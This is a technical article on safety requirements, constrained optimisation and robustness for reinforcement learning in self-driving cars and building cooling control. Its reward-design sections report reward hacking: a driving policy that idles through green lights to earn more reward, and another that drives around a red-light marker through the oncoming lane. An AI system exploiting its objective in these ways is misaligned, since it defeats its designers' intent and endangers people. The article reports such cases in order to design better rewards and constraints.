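# Safety and robustness requirements for reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles and resource management

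## How reinforcement learning controls a car or a shared resource

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. Researchers have applied RL to cars, where the controller sets acceleration and steering, and to shared resources, where it divides cooling, electric power or vehicles among many users. A bad action in either setting can injure people or damage equipment, so engineers seldom let the controller learn from scratch on the real machine. They train it in a simulator or on recorded data, then install it in a car or plant. Many of the safety questions about RL arise because the real system behaves somewhat differently from the simulator or the recorded data.

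### The learning loop

At each step the controller reads the state, a description of its surroundings, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. The controller learns by adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

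- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a, s′), the reward for that step
- μ, the probabilities of the possible starting states
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

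J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The value function V(s) is the same sum starting from state s, and Q(s, a) also fixes the first action, a. Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the algorithm can judge an action by its later consequences. Many algorithms alternate between estimating Q from experience and changing the policy to favour the actions with the highest Q.

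The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the policy looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a system with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.95, which looks about 2 seconds ahead. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use γ = 0.98 for hotel cooling valves on a five-minute cycle, and the same rule gives 50 steps, or a little over four hours. Later rewards still count, but in Murphy's example a crash six seconds away weighs less than a twentieth as much as a crash now. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, dropped discounting. Their policy runs a chiller plant, the central machinery that cools water for a large building, and they average its power use over a fixed window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand.

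A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Real controllers rarely meet this requirement. A car's sensors miss a child behind a parked van, and a thermometer does not show how much heat the walls have stored. Luo and colleagues call their sensor readings a state but acknowledge that the system is not necessarily Markovian with respect to them.

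Sutton and Barto treat anything the controller cannot change at will as part of its environment. By this rule, the environment includes a car's tyres and brakes, as well as the building management system that can alter a cooling command before it reaches the equipment. Any of these may behave differently in service than in training.

### A car and a cooling plant

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. Their simulator puts 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, all following the same policy, an arrangement called self-play. Luo and colleagues' policy recommends setpoints, such as a target water temperature, for ordinary controllers to track. Ali and colleagues' policy directly chooses the valve opening of each cooling unit.

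| | Car (Sisask and colleagues) | Chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) | Hotel valves (Ali and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| What the policy reads | Up to 63 objects and 200 road elements within 100 metres; its own speed, size and next waypoints | 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and equipment status | 21 features per unit, including temperature, humidity, valve position and weather |
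| Action | One of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles | 12 values, covering setpoints and on/off commands | A valve opening from 0 to 100% |
| Reward | Points for waypoints and good lane position, minus penalties for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and harsh acceleration | Minus the energy used in the step | Penalties for discomfort, energy use, valve movement and valve opening |

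A controller for a power grid or a taxi fleet fits the same template, with generators, batteries or idle cars in place of valves.

Each reward function penalizes bad outcomes. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v), and the reward for a waypoint is 0.25. The researchers draw C at random between 0 and 1, so that careful and reckless drivers share the road. For the most careful driver, a crash at 15 metres per second cancels the reward from ten waypoints, and the car also loses any later reward because the crash ends its run. Because this loss is finite, enough expected progress can outweigh a small enough chance of a crash. A poorly chosen reward can also encourage bad behaviour. Ali and colleagues give no bonus for using less energy than the target, because a policy could then collect reward by keeping the valve shut while the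 room became uncomfortable.

### Why training happens in simulators and on logs

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so agents make many errors during training. One of the Tartu models trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, which nobody could gather safely on real roads. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) attributes the field's use of simulation to similar problems, namely that real data are scarce and the consequences of harmful actions are unacceptable. The concern also applies outside driving. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, is based on the premise that operators cannot afford to develop new control strategies on a working supercomputer worth millions of dollars.

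Buildings often lack a usable simulator, since somebody would have to build and maintain a physical model of each one, but they do have records. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed learning from another controller's fixed logs among the main obstacles to practical use. Luo and colleagues trained their model on such logs, with about 10,000 examples for each month of operation, and retrained it every day as new data arrived.

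A log records only what happened under the old controller. This caused a problem for Ali and colleagues when they built a substitute simulator that looked up similar moments in a hotel's records. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so on some units the lookup associated open valves with hot rooms and failed to capture the cooling effect of opening a valve. They abandoned the simulator and now train directly on recorded transitions, with a term that keeps each new policy close to the installed one.

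### How the deployed system differs from training

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between the J(π) a policy earns in each. They argue that a perfect simulator is unachievable, and is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. But the performance gap is a poor measure of safety because it averages over everything in the reward. If collisions are rare, their number could double without changing the average much.

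The most familiar problem is a simulator with the wrong dynamics, such as friction, mass or motor delay, which makes the real machine overshoot or respond sluggishly. Sisask and colleagues vary the coefficient of friction between 0.7 and 1.3, scale steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent either way, and hide all three values from the policy so that it cannot tune itself to one exact car. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simple diagnostic test that sends the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the hardware and compares the responses.

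Training can also teach a policy to exploit a simulator's mistakes, because exploiting some of them raises the reward. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane and received no penalty.

Sensor error can make a machine carry out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong moment. Sisask and colleagues give their policy the exact positions of surrounding objects, but acknowledge that it will not have them on the street, where walls hide things and detectors make mistakes. In a cooling plant, a drifting thermometer could cause damage over weeks.

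Conditions change after training, too. Tyres and pumps wear, new tenants move in, and a summer may be hotter than any in the log.

Other people react to what a controller does, and training often fails to capture this. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method in which one car learns while the others replay recorded human journeys or follow hand-coded rules. A replayed driver never brakes for a car that cuts in. Self-play, in which all the cars learn together, fixes this but creates another problem, because each car learns among partners that behave much as it does. Sisask and colleagues report that their policy relied too much on other vehicles cooperating. Electricity customers and taxi passengers also respond to what a controller offers them, and old demand records do not show how they would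 respond to a new policy.

### How the harms compare

The most serious harm in driving is a collision, which can follow a wrong action within a second or two. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres between decisions, and it makes 3,000 decisions for every one a chiller controller makes. Poor cooling control usually causes discomfort, wasted energy and worn equipment. These harms build up over minutes or days because water and walls store heat. A badly run taxi fleet also causes harm gradually, through longer waits and districts that cars seldom reach.

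Harm that develops slowly can still be serious. One of Luo and colleagues' two test sites contained a clinic, and densely packed servers can overheat quickly if they lose their cooling. Electric power leaves even less room for error, because an overloaded line can disconnect within seconds and shift its load to neighbouring lines. On speed alone, a grid controller may therefore have more in common with the car's controller than with the hotel's.

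Most cooling errors are reversible, because the plant can bring a warm room back to temperature within the hour, but a collision or a burnt-out compressor can't be undone. This affects how much engineers can let a policy learn after installation. Luo and colleagues let their policy try some less certain actions on the live plant, after discarding those that it predicted would break a limit. A car maker would probably struggle to justify the same practice on a public road.

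The cooling plant also has a safe fallback. A fixed set of rules, the Sequence of Operations, ran the equipment before RL and remains in place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Luo and colleagues' policy returns control to these rules when it has no safe action left. A moving car has no equivalent, because stopping in a fast lane is itself hazardous and steering to the verge requires working sensors and software.

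Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider some means of human intervention mandatory for every real-world use of RL. A plant operator on a five-minute cycle has time to read a recommendation and refuse it. Nobody can vet ten steering commands a second, so a person in a car can only take over, and must first notice that something is wrong. Plant operators can also run a policy in shadow mode, where it computes actions from live readings while the old controller continues to run the plant. Ali and colleagues have run their policy only this way. Shadow mode is safe, but it records only the actions the policy would have chosen, so the building's response to them still has to be predicted.

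### Stating a limit, keeping it and showing that it holds

This leads to three requirements that discussions of "safe RL" often conflate. Someone must state the limit, the controller must stay within it when conditions differ from training, and someone must be able to show that it does.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets two example limits for a small delivery vehicle. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and it must not stay in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps. Engineers can test a policy against limits like these. They can't do the same with a weighted sum of penalties, because no total marks the point where safe becomes unsafe. The weights are also hard to choose. Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to get specific penalty values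 for broken limits. A constrained model avoids some of these problems by measuring unsafe behaviour separately from the reward and capping it.

A policy that satisfies its safety constraints in training can violate them in other conditions, for example by keeping a safe distance on every dry simulated road but not on a wet one. A policy can also behave consistently in all weather but always follow too closely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez therefore define robustness, the ability to cope with uncertainty, separately from satisfying safety constraints. Robust methods usually assume that the real dynamics lie within an uncertainty set around the simulator's dynamics, and they train the policy for the worst case in that set.

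A policy's makers also need evidence that it is safe. The policy might be safe even if their only evidence comes from simulator runs, which inherit the simulator's errors. Engineers set out the argument that a system is safe, and the evidence for it, in a safety case.

All three demands apply within stated conditions, called the operational design domain, for which engineers designed the system. These may be certain roads, speeds and weather for a car, or a range of loads and outdoor temperatures for a plant. A limit that holds only on dry roads below 50 kilometres per hour can still be useful if the car stays within those conditions or stops safely before leaving them.

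Functional safety is the engineering discipline that limits risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller or a frozen temperature sensor. It covers only part of the problem here, because an RL policy can cause harm even when all the hardware and software work correctly. For example, it may choose the wrong action in a situation that training never covered.

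## Writing a safety requirement as a constraint

A hazard analysis is a systematic list of the ways a system could cause harm, with the conditions that must hold to prevent each one. Engineers write these conditions in sentences and must translate them into numbers before a learning algorithm can use them. The previous section's rule that the delivery vehicle must not stay in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps already contains a number, but engineers still have several decisions to make.

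### From a sentence to a cost and a budget

The engineer has to define unsafe states in terms the simulator can check at every step. For the delivery vehicle, this might be a marked area around a loading dock, and for a car, it might be any gap of less than two seconds to the vehicle ahead. Each step then gets a cost, most simply 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this cost for its simulated robots. For the delivery vehicle, the total cost of a run is the number of steps spent in the marked area, and the limit is 20.

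This translation may have changed the requirement. The original sentence seems to limit the length of each stay, so ten stays of 15 steps would be acceptable, but the sum includes all 150 steps. To limit each stay, the engineer has to add a timer to the state, because the cost can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Some hazards need a graded cost, such as a collision cost that grows with impact speed. A fixed cost of 1 per collision treats a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian alike. Giving different hazards separate costs and budgets also helps, because under a single total a policy could make up for extra collisions by running fewer red lights.

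Discounting can make a budget meaningless. Suppose 20 steps in the zone out of 1,000 are acceptable, and the budget is set at 20. With γ = 0.95, a vehicle that stays in the zone forever has a discounted cost of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, so every policy meets the budget. *TRC* (2023) writes the limit as d/(1 − γ), where d is an average cost per step. Here d is 0.02, so the discounted budget is 0.4. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by adding up undiscounted costs over a run of fixed length.

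### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary Markov decision process with m cost functions c₁, …, cₘ and m budgets d₁, …, dₘ. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π)

subject to E[cᵢ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γcᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²cᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

J(π) is the expected discounted reward, as before. A policy that exceeds any budget is ruled out, however high its reward. Linear programming finds the best policy exactly if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the dynamics are known. Neural-network controllers for cars and cooling plants need approximate methods.

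The standard CMDP limits an expected cost, meaning an average over many runs, but many safety requirements limit something other than this average. In the table below, C is the total cost of one run and cₜ is the cost at step t.

| Type of limit | Formula | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Harm that adds up across runs, such as wear or energy use |
| Probability of violation | P(C > d) ≤ ε | "No more than one trip in 1,000 may exceed the limit" |
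| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean of C over the worst fraction α of runs ≤ d | Rare runs must not be disastrous |
| Peak cost | E[largest cₜ in the run] ≤ d | A brief extreme does the damage, as with current or temperature |
| Every step | cₜ ≤ d at all t | A condition that must always hold, such as a minimum distance |

A probability limit counts a run that exceeds the budget by one step the same as one that exceeds it by a thousand. CVaR takes the size of the excess into account. It equals the minimum over all real η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/α, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled runs.

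Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected cost averages a moment of danger over the whole journey. A car has to keep its distance at all times because a collision takes only one step. They replace the limit on expected cost with the probability that the system never leaves a set of safe states. For a fixed policy, this probability shrinks roughly like Λⁿ over n steps, where Λ is at most 1. At ten decisions a second, even Λ = 0.9999 gives only about a 3 per cent chance of staying in the safe set for an hour.

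A limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum valve opening, is easiest to enforce when engineers can write it as a formula and check it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call this an explicit constraint. When the system is too complex for a formula, the constraint is implicit, and the algorithm must learn a function that predicts which actions violate it. An absolute limit may also be impossible to meet. If a pedestrian can step out at any moment, perhaps no policy that moves the car can keep the collision probability at zero, and the engineer has to allow a small probability ε.

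### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the budget is an average of 20 time steps per run in the unsafe zone. Policy A spends 18 steps there in every run, while Policy B spends none in 98 per cent of runs and 900 in the other 2 per cent. Both average 18 steps, so both satisfy the expected-cost constraint, and an algorithm that uses only the average cannot distinguish between them.

A CVaR limit separates policies A and B. The worst 5 per cent of policy B's runs consist of the 2 per cent with 900 steps and another 3 per cent with none, so their mean is (0.02 × 900 + 0.03 × 0)/0.05 = 360, compared with 18 for policy A. A probability limit separates the policies only if it is tight enough. Policy B exceeds 20 steps in 2 per cent of runs, so it passes a limit of 5 per cent but fails a limit of 1 per cent.

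Policy B can still be the better choice. Policy A enters the zone in every run and B in only one run in 50, so a limit on the share of runs in which the vehicle enters would favour B. If each step in the zone carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident, A has at least one accident in 1.8 per cent of runs and B in 1.2 per cent. But B is much worse if harm grows with the length of the stay, for example because heat builds up or the vehicle blocks a fire exit. The hazard analysis has to establish how the harm arises before anyone can choose the right kind of limit.

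### Training with a multiplier

The most common way to train on a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. With one cost, and J_C(π) for its expected total, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price in reward of one unit of cost. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its rewards and costs.
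2. Average the costs over the runs to estimate J_C(π).
3. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is now a small step size.

λ rises when the policy exceeds the safety limit, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and falls when the policy is under the limit. Ideally λ settles at the value where the best policy just meets the limit, or at zero if the limit makes no difference.

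The multiplier λ may not settle. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a fast route, which earns 100 points of reward at a cost of 60 steps in the zone, and a slow route, which earns 70 points at no cost. The budget is 20, α is 0.01, and the policy always picks the route with the higher reward after subtracting λ times the cost. The slow route is better once λ passes 0.5. Starting from λ = 0, the vehicle takes the fast route twice, which raises λ to 0.4 and then 0.8. It then takes the slow route twice, which lowers λ to 0.6 and then 0.4, and the fast route is better again. From then on, every fast round is followed by two slow ones. The average cost over this cycle is 20, but a third of the policies in it have a cost of 60, three times the budget.

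The best solution to this CMDP takes the fast route with probability one third, which averages 80 points at a cost of 20. The equal-averages problem remains, because a third of runs still spend 60 steps in the zone.

A neural network changes gradually, so it switches less abruptly, but the delay can let λ rise too high before the measured cost is back within budget. The cost estimate is also noisy. A batch of 50 runs of policy B has a 36 per cent chance of containing no bad runs, in which case the estimated cost is zero and λ falls.

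Achiam and colleagues saw such swings in their experiments. In one task, they rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay within a narrower region. The multiplier method roughly kept the limit until about the 350th training round, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. On simpler tasks, they started the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the policy within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

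Violations during training matter even in a simulator, where they injure nobody, because an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may save a policy that exceeds the budget. They matter more if the policy learns on real equipment. Vignola and colleagues point out that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged, and they require every policy used during training to meet the budget. Meeting this requirement is impossible without prior knowledge, so they assume that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics they consider plausible. Even then, the budget limits only the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it.

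### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, is the main alternative. It tries to keep each intermediate policy close to the budget by taking small steps and predicting the cost of each one. The prediction uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. To move from policy πₖ to the next one, CPO solves

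maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Here the states come from runs of the old policy and the actions from the new one, so the algorithm can estimate the effect of a proposed change from data it already has. These estimates are reliable only near the old policy. D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's, and δ is the upper limit on D. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

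In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and computes a new multiplier at every update, so it never relies on an outdated one. It then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if the estimated cost is too high. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no step within the trust region can fix this, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

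Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an exact update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The practical algorithm also adds approximation and sampling errors. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

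The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. CPO kept the cost near its limit in all the tasks, while the multiplier method often over- or under-corrected. But the tasks used simulated robots with one constraint each, which is much simpler than driving a car in traffic. TRC later adapted CPO's basic step to CVaR limits, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from it. Lin and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, which improves the reward while the policy is within its cost limit and reduces the cost when it isn't.

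In the two simplest tasks, CPO's cost settled almost exactly at the limit. A constraint doesn't reward a policy for being safer than the limit requires, so the policy will usually go right up to the limit if doing so earns reward. Engineers who want fewer than 20 steps in the zone when this sacrifices little reward can lower the limit or also keep a small penalty in the reward.

### Fixed penalties and badly designed driving rewards

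A fixed penalty is the Lagrangian with λ held constant. The designer chooses how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour, but how much of it occurs also depends on the rest of the reward. With a constraint, the designer limits the amount of unsafe behaviour directly, and λ is adjusted during training to meet that limit. This avoids having to guess λ, which is hard. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 led to enormous violations, while a penalty of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward.

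In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and found that badly chosen penalties were the norm. For nine of the papers, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

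They also calculated how much crash risk each reward function would accept. If p is the share of trips that succeed and the rest end in a crash, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

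The same check works on newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms count and a parked car scores zero, driving scores higher on average than staying parked even when 71 per cent of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62 per cent in a collision with a pedestrian. Including the points for speed and progress would raise these percentages. The calculation covers only the reward, and a separate limit on collisions could rule such policies out.

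One remedy is to make the penalty very large, as *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) does so that avoiding collisions outweighs every other objective. But an untrained agent crashes often, and if every attempt to drive ends in a huge penalty, it may learn not to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome for a reward that contains only a collision penalty, where the best strategy is often to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. A Lagrange multiplier also changes the weight during training, but in response to the measured cost.

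Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, including deaths, rather than using constraints as the main remedy. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Their approach has an advantage over a budget because it still rewards safety improvements below the limit. It is less suitable where a regulator has set a maximum that may not be exceeded in exchange for other benefits.

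Another common fault is reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually helps instead of the outcome itself. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still includes such a term, which makes learning easier but also penalises a car for moving over to give a cyclist more room. Shaping avoids this problem if the term added to each reward has the form γf(s′) − f(s), where f is any function of the state. These terms cancel from one step to the next, so they change every policy's expected total by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies the same.

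Leaving an outcome out of the reward is equally risky, because training then gives the policy no signal about it. *PerlAD* (2026) reports a low driving score for a policy trained only on a distance reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns more reward by behaving in a way its designers did not want. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in Roach, a popular RL planner for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward pays the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, so the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one.

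They replaced this reward with the percentage of the route completed at each step, multiplied by factors below 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and deducts one more point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so waiting adds nothing. The new reward did worse at first, with a driving score of 21 against 34 for Roach's. When they quadrupled the data in each training batch, its score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. Training on 300 million samples raised the score to 64.

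This fixes the loophole at the traffic light, but it doesn't set a limit on collisions. Under the published formula, a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns none, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' first comparison. A crash also loses the car fewer points the farther along the route it happens, from about 101 at the start to about 2 with 1 per cent of the route left.

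Scores based on human ratings can have loopholes too. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a score that compares its planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The standard score checks the path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the car's planned position can drift in between. It also uses whichever rated path gives the highest score, so a policy can specialise in the easiest one. For training, the researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and combined all the rated paths using fixed weights. The standard score rose from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 scenes kept out of training. Over all 438 scenes, including those used for training, it rose from 7.4 to 8.6, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the training scenes.

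Moving a safety rule from the reward to a constraint does not close this kind of loophole. The Tartu policy that drove around the line marking a red light would have had a cost of zero under any constraint that counted crossings of that line. Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes also works for costs. An engineer edits a run just enough to remove its bad behaviour, then compares the total cost of the original and edited runs. If the original's total is no higher, the cost function does not capture the hazard.

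## Stating how far reality may differ from the simulator

A policy can exceed its cost budget on the road even when the cost function captures the hazard exactly. The expected cost also depends on the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), and the simulator's dynamics, on which the policy was trained, may differ from the real ones. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because its training model did not match the real machine.

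### The worst case over a set of dynamics

Robust methods replace the single simulator with an uncertainty set U. It contains the nominal model P₀, which is the simulator or a model estimated from data, and all the other dynamics that the engineers consider plausible. Let J(π, P) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under dynamics P, and J_C(π, P) its expected discounted cost. The robust value of a policy is its lowest J(π, P) for any P in U. Its robust cost is the highest J_C(π, P). Stated in costs, Wang and colleagues' robust constrained problem is

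maximise the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in U

subject to the maximum of J_Cᵢ(π, P) over all P in U ≤ dᵢ, for every i from 1 to m.

A policy that meets these constraints keeps every expected cost within its limit under any dynamics in the set, and the solution has the highest guaranteed reward among such policies. As in a standard CMDP, each limit applies to the average cost over runs. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same worst-case approach to the peak cost.

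The minimum reward and the maximum cost may come from different dynamics. A delivery vehicle might earn the least reward with a weak motor and incur the highest cost with weak brakes. This makes training harder than in an ordinary CMDP.

For fixed dynamics, the expected cost V_C(s) from state s satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates each state's cost to the costs of the states that may follow it:

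V_C(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [c(s, a, s′) + γV_C(s′)]

The robust Bellman equation inserts a maximum:

V_C(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) max Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [c(s, a, s′) + γV_C(s′)]

Here the maximum is over the next-state probabilities that U allows for that state and action. The version for rewards uses a minimum. An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side for every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 69 passes are enough to halve it.

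### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately. This gives the right answer only if U is rectangular, meaning that any dynamics allowed for one state and action can occur with any dynamics allowed for the others. Grand-Clément also describes a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the dynamics vary independently between states but may be linked across the actions within a state.

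Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute because the search for it becomes another Markov decision process, in which an imaginary opponent picks the dynamics in each state. Without rectangularity, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, even for a single fixed policy, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works on every instance. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that builds an uncertainty set in which finding the worst dynamics would also solve a classic hard problem, determining whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start.

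However, a rectangular set can include combinations that no real machine could produce. Suppose a delivery vehicle has a misaligned wheel that pulls it either left or right, and nobody knows which. It passes a loading dock on its left and later a ditch on its right. The chance of hitting each hazard is 0.02 if the wheel pulls towards it and zero otherwise. A real vehicle pulls the same way all day, so its expected number of accidents is 0.02. In the rectangular worst case, the wheel pulls left at the dock and right at the ditch, which doubles the figure to 0.04. If the budget is 0.03, a policy would fail this worst-case test even though it is acceptable whichever way the wheel pulls.

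It also ignores what a policy could learn during a run. A policy with memory could notice the pull at the dock and correct for it at the ditch. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the policy chooses between two actions every second step, without being told which leads to a reward of 1 and which to a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory has a guaranteed value of about 25, while one that remembers the result of its first choice has about 49. The gain depends on the dynamics staying the same throughout the run.

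### What a 1 per cent error does to a budget

Suppose a controller fails with probability p = 0.001 at each step, a failure costs 1 and ends the run, and γ = 0.99. Each step either fails, at a cost of 1, or leads to a future with the same expected cost, discounted once:

V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × γV, so V = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With the simulator's failure probability, this gives

V = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.091

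which is within a budget of 0.1.

Now let 1 per cent of transitions go to any state at all. This is a contamination set, which contains all dynamics of the form (1 − R)P₀ + Rq, where R is 0.01 here and q is any distribution over next states. In the worst case, q always leads to failure:

p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

V = 0.01099 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98901) = 0.01099 / 0.02088 ≈ 0.53

The cost is now more than five times the budget. (The number 0.01099 appears in both calculations only because R happens to equal 1 − γ.) This controller stays within budget only if R is at most about 0.00011, or one transition in 9,000.

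A controller that never fails in the simulator still has p = 0.01 in the worst case and a cost of about 0.50, so a better controller would not solve the problem. The set allows a failure to follow any action in any state, so in the worst case even a parked car has a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step.

Contamination sets are popular mainly because they are easy to work with. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts one for this reason, noting that the exact uncertainty set is rarely known in practice. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that, without constraints, the best robust policy for such a set is the best ordinary policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − R), so the set may achieve little. In the example, this factor is 0.9801, so the policy looks about 50 steps ahead instead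 of 100, which gives a car no particular reason to brake earlier on a wet road.

### Other ways to measure the difference

Many other sets contain all dynamics within a chosen distance ρ of the nominal model. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) defines three common distances, which the table compares with contamination. The last two columns show each set applied to the example above, with R or ρ equal to 0.01.

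| Set | Next-state probabilities it allows | Highest failure probability | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − R)P₀ + Rq, for any q | 0.01099 | 0.53 |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences between P(s′) and P₀(s′) is at most ρ | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ P(s′) ln(P(s′)/P₀(s′)) ≤ ρ | 0.0082 | 0.45 |
| Chi-square | Σ (P(s′) − P₀(s′))²/P₀(s′) ≤ ρ | 0.0042 | 0.29 |

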